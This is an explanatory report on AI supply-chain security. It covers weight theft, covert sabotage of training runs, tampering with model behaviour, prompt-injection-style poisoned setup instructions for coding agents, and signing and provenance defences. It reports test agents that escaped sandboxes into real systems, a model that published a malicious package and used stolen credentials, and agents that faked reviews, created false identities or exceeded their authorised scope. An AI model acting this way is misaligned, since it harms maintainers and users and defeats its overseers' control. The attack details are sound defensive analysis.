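An attacker who has compromised a library, a model file or a server's firmware could use that access to steal model weights, sabotage a training run, change how a model behaves, or take over or shut down the service that runs it. A thief would have to get a very large file past the company's network monitoring, but sabotaging a training run doesn't require taking any files out. These aims need different access and leave different traces, and only some of them would harm other operators.

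### Stealing weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed study of theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government for it. The study lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, the vast majority of which attackers have used against real targets. Three go through the supply chain: the services and equipment a developer uses, the code it builds into its own programs, and the vendors that hold its information. The study lists deliberate compromise of machine-learning components separately. The other methods range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

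To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to reach a machine that holds them in readable form. Encryption protects a stored copy, but an ordinary inference server decrypts the weights to use them, and a popular model runs on many servers.

Copying also takes time, because the weights of a leading model can fill terabytes. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy at a gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Developers can slow a thief by capping the traffic that leaves sensitive systems. Text answers are small, so a cap on one machine may not bother its users. But a service that sends out hundreds of millions of answers a day produces terabytes of ordinary traffic in which a theft could hide. Some of RAND's specialists thought such caps extremely useful and unlikely to disrupt work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal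 work.

A theft should leave traces in access logs and network records, unless the thief controls those too. But nothing stops working, and the owner still has its copy. The theft doesn't directly harm other operators. A component that several developers share could give a thief access to all of them, but each theft would take separate work, as it did for the SolarWinds attackers.

A model's owner can cut off unauthorized users but cannot take back stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models in 2026. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody had taken any weights.

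### The security levels that developers have reached

RAND also defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. The table lists the supply-chain measures that each level adds to those of the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Supply-chain measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Checking a program's reputation before adopting it |
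| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Reviewing the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Keeping a software inventory, and holding suppliers to the developer's own standard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Running only approved programs, and requiring SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Using software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

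RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The last row of the table helps explain why, since a developer that depends on thousands of outside packages and another company's chips cannot quickly replace them. The specialists also disagreed about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no measures would seriously hinder the most capable states.

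In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that it protects the weights of its most capable models against most attackers outside governments. It excluded from this claim state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, whatever their skill. The company therefore claims less protection against insiders than SL3 requires.

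*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 and notes that Anthropic has some SL4 controls, such as letting only approved programs run on employees' devices. The rating is an outsider's judgement based on published documents, and no independent audit of the levels has appeared. A later RAND study, on protecting research ideas instead of weights, says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower levels' measures.

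No leading developer is known to have claimed SL4 or SL5 in 2026. Anthropic's second risk report states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop nation-state attackers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's recommendations to the industry name SL4, according to another commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Work on the higher levels has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for the top level. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims by July 2027 to greatly harden the systems that hold and train its models. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

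RAND's security levels cover only theft, not attacks that damage a model or its service, so a developer at SL4 could still be poorly protected against sabotage. Many of the same controls would help, but a cap on outgoing traffic does not stop an attacker who has no need to take anything out.

### Degrading a training run

During training, each chip in the cluster calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on a batch of data. The cluster combines the gradients, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. A saboteur could interfere with these calculations through a numerical library, a compiler, a driver or the firmware of a few machines. The interference would probably have to last for days or months. Its only trace would be some wrong numbers among many correct ones, with no suspicious network traffic.

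Even when there is no attacker, a chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156. Such faults usually come from hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025).

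Large training runs have so many hardware problems that one caused by an attacker would hardly stand out. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips involved 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and six to silent data corruption. Google wrote in its 2023 report on Gemini that it expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. These figures include only the faults that somebody noticed.

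#### How a small error adds up

Suppose that an error e enters the gradient at every step. The update to a weight w is then

w(next) = w − η(g + e),

where g is the correct gradient and η sets the size of the step. If the errors are random, with typical size σ and an average of zero, they mostly cancel, and after T steps they have moved the weight by about ησ√T. A constant error b does not cancel and moves the weight by ηbT. Over a million steps, the random errors add up to about 1,000ησ and the constant error to 1,000,000ηb. A constant error can therefore be a thousand times smaller than the random ones and still move the weight as far.

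Gradients vary randomly from one batch to the next, which hides a small constant error. If the error b is a thousandth of the standard deviation of that variation, an engineer averaging the gradients of one weight would need about four million steps before the error reached two standard errors, which is more steps than the training run has.

The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because later gradients tend to undo changes that make the model worse. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that corrupted training could end with different weights even though the loss, the usual measure of the model's error, stayed similar. A developer who watches only the loss could miss such a change, but different weights can work equally well, so an error small enough to go unnoticed may also do no harm. A saboteur needs an error that damages the finished model but looks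 harmless during training.

Some training calculations are more sensitive to faults than others. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, introduced faults into different parts of the training calculation. Faults in the part that decides which earlier words to attend to caused lasting deviations when they occurred while the model was processing text. During gradient computation, the effect of a fault depended much more on the range of gradient sizes than on the fault's location. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found effects ranging from changes that resembled harmless noise to sudden jumps in the loss and lasting differences in the weights.

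#### Checks that would expose it

The most direct check is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious, and found that this effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The protection in *TrainSDC* repeats only the most sensitive calculations and monitors or adjusts others. It added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time of two small models. Both methods target accidental faults. An attacker who knew what a detector measured could try to stay below its threshold.

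Random checks are harder to evade. If an attacker corrupts a fraction f of the steps and the developer repeats k steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one corrupted step is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 1% of steps corrupted, 300 repeated steps give a 95% chance, and they are only 0.03% of a run of a million steps.

This works under two conditions. The software must do its calculations in a fixed order, since otherwise harmless rounding differences could hide a small deliberate one. The repeat must also run on machines and software that the attacker has not compromised. Repeating the calculation on a second chip exposes a fault in the first, but it does not expose a tampered library, which gives the same wrong answer on every machine that uses it. The developer therefore needs a second implementation of the library, just as Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check the first.

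To repeat an old training step, developers need the weights from just before it. They regularly save these, along with the other settings needed to resume training, in files called checkpoints. After an ordinary crash, they go back to the latest checkpoint and lose little work. If sabotage had begun three weeks earlier, they would lose three weeks of work, or more if they had kept no checkpoint that old or didn't know when the sabotage began.

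Evaluations test what the model can do, so they are the best check on whether the damage matters. Developers also use smaller training runs to predict how well a large model should perform, and a shortfall gives them a reason to investigate. But a poor choice of data can also cause a shortfall, and if the small runs used the same tampered library, the prediction would already include some of the damage.

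#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of sabotage made to look like normal operation. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and found that it targeted the machines that control gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that Iran used at Natanz to enrich uranium. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. RAND notes that it used at least four flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

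One part of Stuxnet interfered with valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, found that this part first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then played them to the control room in a loop. Another part briefly changed the centrifuges' speed at intervals of about a month, according to the security firm Symantec. The centrifuges had an unreliable design and often broke down anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 of them.

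A saboteur of AI training could hide behind the same two things, false readings and equipment that people already expect to fail. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers by Symantec's count, but its sabotage code acted only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment. Someone who tampered with a popular AI library would need a similar condition. Otherwise the damage would reach every operator that used the library, including those in the saboteur's own country, and any of them might discover it.

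Sabotaging AI training differs from the Stuxnet attack in other ways. A training team can go back to an earlier checkpoint, and it can rerun last month's calculation on other machines to see whether the result is the same. The operators at Natanz could not restore a broken centrifuge or rerun past enrichment. Stuxnet's makers also knew what excess speed and pressure do to a spinning tube. The effect of a small numerical error on a large model is much harder to predict, and testing the attack properly would require a training run of similar size. No case of covertly degraded AI training is publicly known.

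### Changing a model's behaviour

An attacker can change a model's behaviour at many points, which differ in the access and time they require. Someone with no inside access can put poisoned documents on the web and wait months for a developer to train on them. An intruder in the training cluster can alter the data or the weights directly. Once the model is running, changing the instructions it receives with each request takes minutes.

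The last of these has happened. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, said someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. People noticed the change quickly because it affected so many conversations. A backdoor with a rare trigger would have been much harder to spot.

The traces an attack leaves depend on when the change happens. If someone edits the weights after training, the file no longer matches the fingerprint the developer recorded, so comparing the two exposes the edit. A change made during training is already in the file when the developer records the fingerprint, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. If the attacker alters the inference server, the weights remain unchanged but users get different answers.

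Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a running service's answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, the stream of text units going into and out of its models. It found one extremely rare, harmless error through these signatures. This suggests that the check can detect small discrepancies, but an attacker who controlled the signing software could presumably sign altered answers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, lists both malicious modification and theft of weights as critical safety incidents.

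A change to a private model affects only that model's users, while a change to popular open weights can also spread to the models that other developers build from them. A compromised gateway could affect many providers' models at once without changing their weights, by rewriting requests and answers as they pass through.

### Controlling or disabling deployed services

An attacker who wants to take over or shut down a service needs control of the machines that run it. They could get it through the cluster's job scheduler, an administrator's credentials, or the servers' management controllers. The attack could then take minutes. Operators would notice a shutdown immediately, though they may not know the cause. An attacker who keeps the service running to read users' requests or use the chips for their own work can stay hidden for much longer.

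The operator can restart from backups if it still has clean copies of the weights and software. Recovery is much slower if the attacker has also wiped the backups or damaged the firmware on thousands of machines. NotPetya nearly destroyed every backup of Maersk's login servers.

Shared servers give an attacker another way in. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server with AI chips, called the host, and put each program in its own container to keep it separate. The containers still share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A container has no access to the chips by default, so Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides it. As each container starts, the toolkit runs small set-up programs called hooks, which have extensive rights over the host.

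In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed a flaw in how the toolkit handled these hooks. A customer who supplied a malicious container could break out of it and gain full control of the host, then read or alter other customers' models and data on the same machine, or stop their programs. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and quotes Nvidia's warning that an attack might lead to data tampering and denial of service. CISA's assessment of 18 July 2025, included in MITRE's official record of the flaw, lists no known exploitation and a "total" technical impact.

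This flaw was accidental, and its reach was limited. An attacker had to run a container on a vulnerable host, and would then have reached the other customers on that host. To attack other clouds, they would have had to rent machines there too, and CISA did not consider the attack automatable. Operators who let no outsiders onto their machines were much less exposed, but a backdoor planted in the toolkit itself would reach them too.

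### Sabotage as a way to deter rivals

Governments might want to disable AI projects for strategic reasons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could stop any one country from using AI to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. The argument has four steps:

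1. A state that was first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could gain decisive power over others.
2. Its rivals would rather sabotage the project than accept that outcome.
3. Sabotage is relatively easy, with methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. Each state knows this and so has reason not to attempt a bid for dominance.

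Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The developers admit that they cannot reliably keep out the most capable states, which supports part of the third step. But breaking into a project is easier than stopping it. A developer with clean checkpoints might lose a few weeks to an attack and then resume with better defences.

Attribution is a problem because a threat works only if the other side recognises it. Covert sabotage that looks like a run of bad chips may delay a project, but it won't persuade anybody to give the project up. A genuine run of bad chips could also look like an attack, and a government might blame the wrong country. Under the strategy, covert attacks are only the first option, and states can move on to attacks that are clearly deliberate. Those attacks make the threat clear, but giving up secrecy increases the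 danger of retaliation.

Escalation is therefore the more serious objection. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike first, at a project that its owner may consider peaceful. Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticised the nuclear comparison in 2025. The strategy calls for states to make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and to build large data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the risk of misunderstanding or mass casualties, but they do not guarantee that a country whose data centre has been bombed will respond with restraint.

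Sabotage might also be unreliable. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that a state watching the visible signs of AI progress, such as chips and data centres, could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. It might then act too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that intelligence services have many ways to watch large projects and that deterrence does not require perfect information. Their reply is persuasive for projects that need enormous data centres, but less so if a smaller group could achieve the same result with better methods.

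A supply-chain compromise would be especially poorly suited to this purpose. A state that announced a backdoor in a rival's software would soon lose it, because the rival would search for it and remove it. If the state kept the backdoor secret, the rival would have no specific threat to fear.

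## AI agents that install or attack software packages

In most of the attacks described so far, a developer chose the package that turned out to be malicious, or something that depended on it. Developers can now leave that choice to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. When asked to set up a project, the agent reads the project's instructions, works out which packages it needs and runs the install commands. These commands run with the developer's permissions, so a malicious package can read whatever the developer can, including cloud keys and publishing credentials. Bagmar and Saraf point out that the agent also removes the brief pause before a person presses Enter, when they might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. Agents often approve their own commands.

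Agents also often choose old versions of packages. In tests for *YUL* (2026), a tool that checks these choices, agents declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. Old versions are more likely to have known flaws. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people.

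### Package names that do not exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, the same command installs the attacker's package. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It works like a look-alike package, except that the wrong name comes from the model rather than from a user's typing mistake.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) measured how often AI-generated code refers to packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages in commercial models' output did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the researchers also reran 500 of the prompts ten times each, and 43% of the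 invented names appeared in all ten runs. An attacker can therefore ask a model typical developer questions and register packages under the invented names that recur.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others, at 4.8%. But the best rate was no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's in the original study. Churilov had at first counted some correct code as naming nonexistent packages, mostly where a package's name differs from the name programmers use to load it, which made the first results about a fifth too high. The 2024 figures may include similar errors, so the comparison between years is rough.

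More capable models have come out since April, and many people run much smaller ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved reference material before they answered cut this to 11.5%.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of several AI companies, though registries also have only a short list to block. PyPI told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

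Few attackers seem to have exploited this so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

These studies asked models to write code but did not let them run it, whereas an agent can look up a package's name before installing it. In a small check by Bagmar and Saraf, seven models had to infer from a project's code that it needed Celery, and all named the right package every time. Celery is well known, so this is weak evidence about obscure packages.

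### Poisoned setup instructions

Bagmar and Saraf mainly studied a different attack, in which the bad package already exists and the project's own files direct the agent to it. Their attacker edits only documentation and settings, for example by proposing a small change to the README. They built twelve such scenarios and tested them on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and decides when to ask for permission. Each agent received the same request to set up the project and check that it worked, with no mention of security.

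An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided it or warned about it before installing anything. The table adds up the results for all nine combinations in seven of the tests.

| What the project contained | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| An untrusted registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 |
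| An untrusted registry hidden in the list of dependencies | 25 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| A version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

The agents were much better at recognising misspelled package names than suspect registries. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because misspelled packages appear often in the security advisories that models learn from, while companies routinely use extra registries for legitimate reasons. Look-alike names, which have worked well against people, may be a poor way to attack agents. The result for registries on the same machine is the weakest evidence of failure, because developers often run a registry there for testing.

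Results varied widely between agents. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness caught everything except the vulnerable versions. When Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model on identical files in another harness, Copilot CLI, it caught the registry on the same machine in only 9 of 30 runs, compared with 10 of 10 in Claude Code. They attribute this to Claude Code's pause for approval before each command. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the outside registry in all ten runs in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code. Copilot CLI's standing instructions to the model emphasize security more. A company that tests a model in one harness therefore can't assume the result will hold in another.

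In 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code, Opus mentioned the vulnerable version after installing it. A late warning is still useful for a known flaw, which does no harm until somebody exploits it, but a malicious package may already have run its code by then.

#### Defences they tested

The simplest defence was to add security advice to the request. OpenAI's Codex models caught none of the hidden registries without advice, but 93% with the most specific advice, which was to examine names and sources. The same advice did not help them catch vulnerable versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions, it refused the vulnerable one in all ten runs, up from two. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but rarely used it unless the instructions named the problem.

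They also wrote a small program that intercepts an install command and checks the package's name, source and version by fixed rules. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tested. It missed only the misleading error message, which every agent had caught unaided, so the two methods complement each other. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. At that rate, a project that lists 20 packages would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

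This is a promising result for about 400 lines of code, but Bagmar and Saraf designed the program for these attacks. It reads only one kind of install command, and an attacker who knew the rules could try another. Attackers can also influence an agent without using project files. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious "skills", add-on instructions that steer an agent's choice of package.

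### Agents that carry out attacks

Agents can also be the attackers. In February 2026, an agent called hackerbot-claw stole the Trivy token, and the theft eventually led to the malicious LiteLLM releases. Most of the detailed evidence since then comes from security tests, some of which accidentally harmed outsiders.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Willison (2026) says the aim was to get the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Neither aim required changing anyone's models.

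An intruder who could replace files on Hugging Face might reach everyone who downloaded them, so whether the files were altered matters more than the agents' motives. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the access to production systems but mentions no altered models or packages. That is not evidence that every file was intact. Confirming that no file was changed would require comparing the hosted files with fingerprints recorded before the intrusion and stored out of the agents' reach.

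#### The package that ran on 15 systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems. One of these was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

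Mythos 5's task in the test was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring and the classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse) that protect its public models, though Mythos 5 still had its usual safety training. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026.

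The incident is good evidence that a model can carry out this kind of attack from start to finish. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it knew the victims were real, or if the normal safeguards were on. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attack. The attack's reach was also small. The package had no existing users, whereas LiteLLM's malicious versions spread under a name developers already trusted.

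#### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, 19 actions in all. OpenAI says the instructions limited the agents to simulated networks, and that its GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their cyber classifiers, and the programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions. In one case he describes, an agent tried to get a malicious change into a real project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it. The attempt failed. The XZ Utils attacker probably used false identities in a similar way, and agents could make such deception much easier.

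In September, AISI reported results from a fully simulated test in which OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

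OpenAI nevertheless says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the company's own test, as quoted by Socket, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This result and the earlier one could both be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. Staying within scope in one test doesn't guarantee that Astra will do so in another.

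#### Criminals and states

Attackers can use AI for only part of an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software. Amazon said that generative AI was already changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems. Better disguise would help attackers more against checks of a package's appearance, such as a quick look at its description, than against tools that run the package and record what it does.

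### AI systems that screen packages

Language models can also help to find malicious releases. GPT-5 flagged the XZ Utils backdoor, but that was a single case, and the backdoor was already famous. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was 97% accurate at sorting written descriptions of 999 known attacks into five types, which is a different task from finding malicious releases. The collection included no harmless packages, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

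*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) tested actual packages. Its tool identifies which of a package's functions a particular program uses. A language model then writes short test programs that call those functions, and the tool runs them in a restricted environment, recording network connections, new processes and changes to files. Where possible, the tool compares this behaviour with that of an earlier version, and fixed rules decide whether the new version is malicious. Because the model only writes the test programs, it can't produce a correct verdict simply by remembering a famous attack.

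In five trials covering four real attacks, the tool detected the malicious release four times. It raised no alarms on 100 harmless packages. In two of the attacks, the tool had to call the package's functions because loading the package revealed nothing. It missed LiteLLM 1.82.7 in one trial because the test program never started the gateway, which contained the malicious code. "Clean" was a reasonable verdict for that program, but its developer would still have had a malicious package installed and might have started the gateway later.

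One of the four detections is doubtful because the tool had no earlier version of DurableTask to compare with, and two of the three suspicious connections it counted belonged to its own test environment.

Even with no false alarms in 100 packages, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare malicious releases are. If a fraction p of releases are malicious, and a scanner catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of its alarms that are correct is

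ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious and the scanner catches 80% of malicious releases. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, only about one alarm in 375 would be correct, and people would soon stop reading the alarms. With a rate of 0.01%, 44% of alarms would be correct. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is that low would require scanning about 30,000 harmless releases without a false alarm.

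## What signing, rebuilding and containment can prove or prevent

Scanners sometimes misjudge whether a release is harmful. Many other defences don't require that judgement. Some verify a narrower fact about a file, such as who published it or which build pipeline produced it, but an attack can succeed even when that fact is true. Others limit the damage a malicious release can do, even if no one has recognised it as malicious.

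### What each check establishes

An ordinary signature shows which key signed a file, but not whether the file is current. An attacker who controls a download server could therefore offer an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw. Under The Update Framework, a set of rules for distributing software updates, the repository also signs a short-lived list of its current files. Different keys sign different parts, and the most important keys can stay offline, so stealing one key doesn't give an attacker control of everything.

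A framework called in-toto covers the steps before release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, such as fetching the source, compiling it or packaging the result, and the people or machines allowed to perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. Users can then check that nobody changed a file between steps.

Sigstore removes the need to guard a signing key for years. A developer or build pipeline logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The signatures go into a public log, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes. A project can search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

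Trusted publishing uses the same kind of login to control releases. Maintainers tell the registry which of their project's workflows (automated jobs) may publish, and those workflows then need no stored credential. According to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. It works only with certain build services, so some maintainers still need tokens.

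Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades builds. At Level 1, the project provides a record of how it built a file. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with each other or accessing its signing key.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. Model signing applies an ordinary digital signature to an AI model. A signing tool takes a fingerprint of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of fingerprints, so a user can detect a replaced file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of such a tool in April 2025.

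| Defence | What a successful check establishes | An attack that leaves this true |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key's holder signed exactly this file | SolarWinds signed the altered Orion update itself |
| The Update Framework | The repository currently offers this file | A thief publishes a malicious new version through the normal route |
| in-toto | Authorised parties performed each step, and nobody changed the files in between | An authorised maintainer adds code during his own step, as with XZ Utils |
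| Sigstore | Someone using this account or workflow signed the file at the logged time | An attacker takes over the workflow |
| Trusted publishing | The release came from the workflow the project registered | The same takeover |
| SLSA Level 2 | The named build service recorded this source and workflow | Other code interferes with the build while it runs |
| SLSA Level 3 | The same, and no other build interfered | The source is itself malicious |
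| Component inventory | The maker says the product contains these versions | The inventory correctly lists XZ Utils 5.6.1, which nobody yet knows is malicious |
| Model signing | The files have not changed since the signer signed them | Someone poisoned the training data earlier |

An inventory is most useful after a discovery, because an operator can search it for the bad version instead of inspecting every machine.

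Most package signatures also don't show which registry a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) compares the main registries and finds that only two, the .NET registry and the one shared by Erlang and Elixir, sign packages in a way that identifies the registry. In the PyTorch attack, the installer fetched torchtriton from the wrong registry. A valid signature by the fake package's publisher would not have revealed that mistake.

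Few packages have provenance attestations. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry) and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. The share of downloads with attestations could be higher if popular projects adopt them first. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a source repository, so users would not know which source to expect in an attestation.

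### TanStack's valid attestations

TanStack published through a registered workflow, so the attackers did not need to find a stored npm credential. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory on the attack, explains how they used the workflow without editing it. They proposed a change to the project from outside, which triggered a different workflow that ran their code with the project's access. That code altered a cache, a store of files that workflows share to save time. When the release workflow loaded the cache, it ran the attackers' code, which took the workflow's temporary identity token from memory and published the packages.

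That token was enough both to publish and to obtain a signature. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and build service because the project's own pipeline had produced them. A user who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the malicious packages.

Several reports said the packages had valid SLSA Level 3 attestations, which would mean the highest build level had failed. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids one build from putting false entries in another's cache, reading the service's secrets or affecting the environment of a later build. The attack did all three, so a service that met Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache.

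The reply is convincing about the cache, but it also shows that Level 3 does not cover the unsafe workflow that first ran the attackers' code or prove that the source and the build's instructions are harmless. SLSA also admits that Level 3 moves trust elsewhere. On GitHub, a project reaches this level by using a shared build workflow, so its users must trust whoever controls that workflow. Users who insisted on Level 3 would have to reject every package that has only npm's built-in provenance.

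Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because a test step found a problem, which was a warning sign outside the attestations. SLSA suggests an alert for any release from a failed run and says this could have shortened the exposure by hours. Standard verification tools do not check whether the run failed, and a more careful attacker could have let it finish normally.

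Provenance would have been more useful against both attacks on LiteLLM. In March the attackers uploaded their releases directly to PyPI, so the releases could not have had an attestation from the project's pipeline. In October they used the pipeline but changed its source. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image named the look-alike repository, "Berri-AI". A rule that accepted only "BerriAI" would have rejected the image. Accurate build records can prevent such an attack only if someone writes and enforces a rule like this.

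Version 1.2 of SLSA can also record how the source changed, including whether the repository's protections were on and who reviewed each change. Such a record might also have helped in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, writes that the attacker first tried and failed to get approval for the change to the release pipeline. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

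### Waiting before installing a new release

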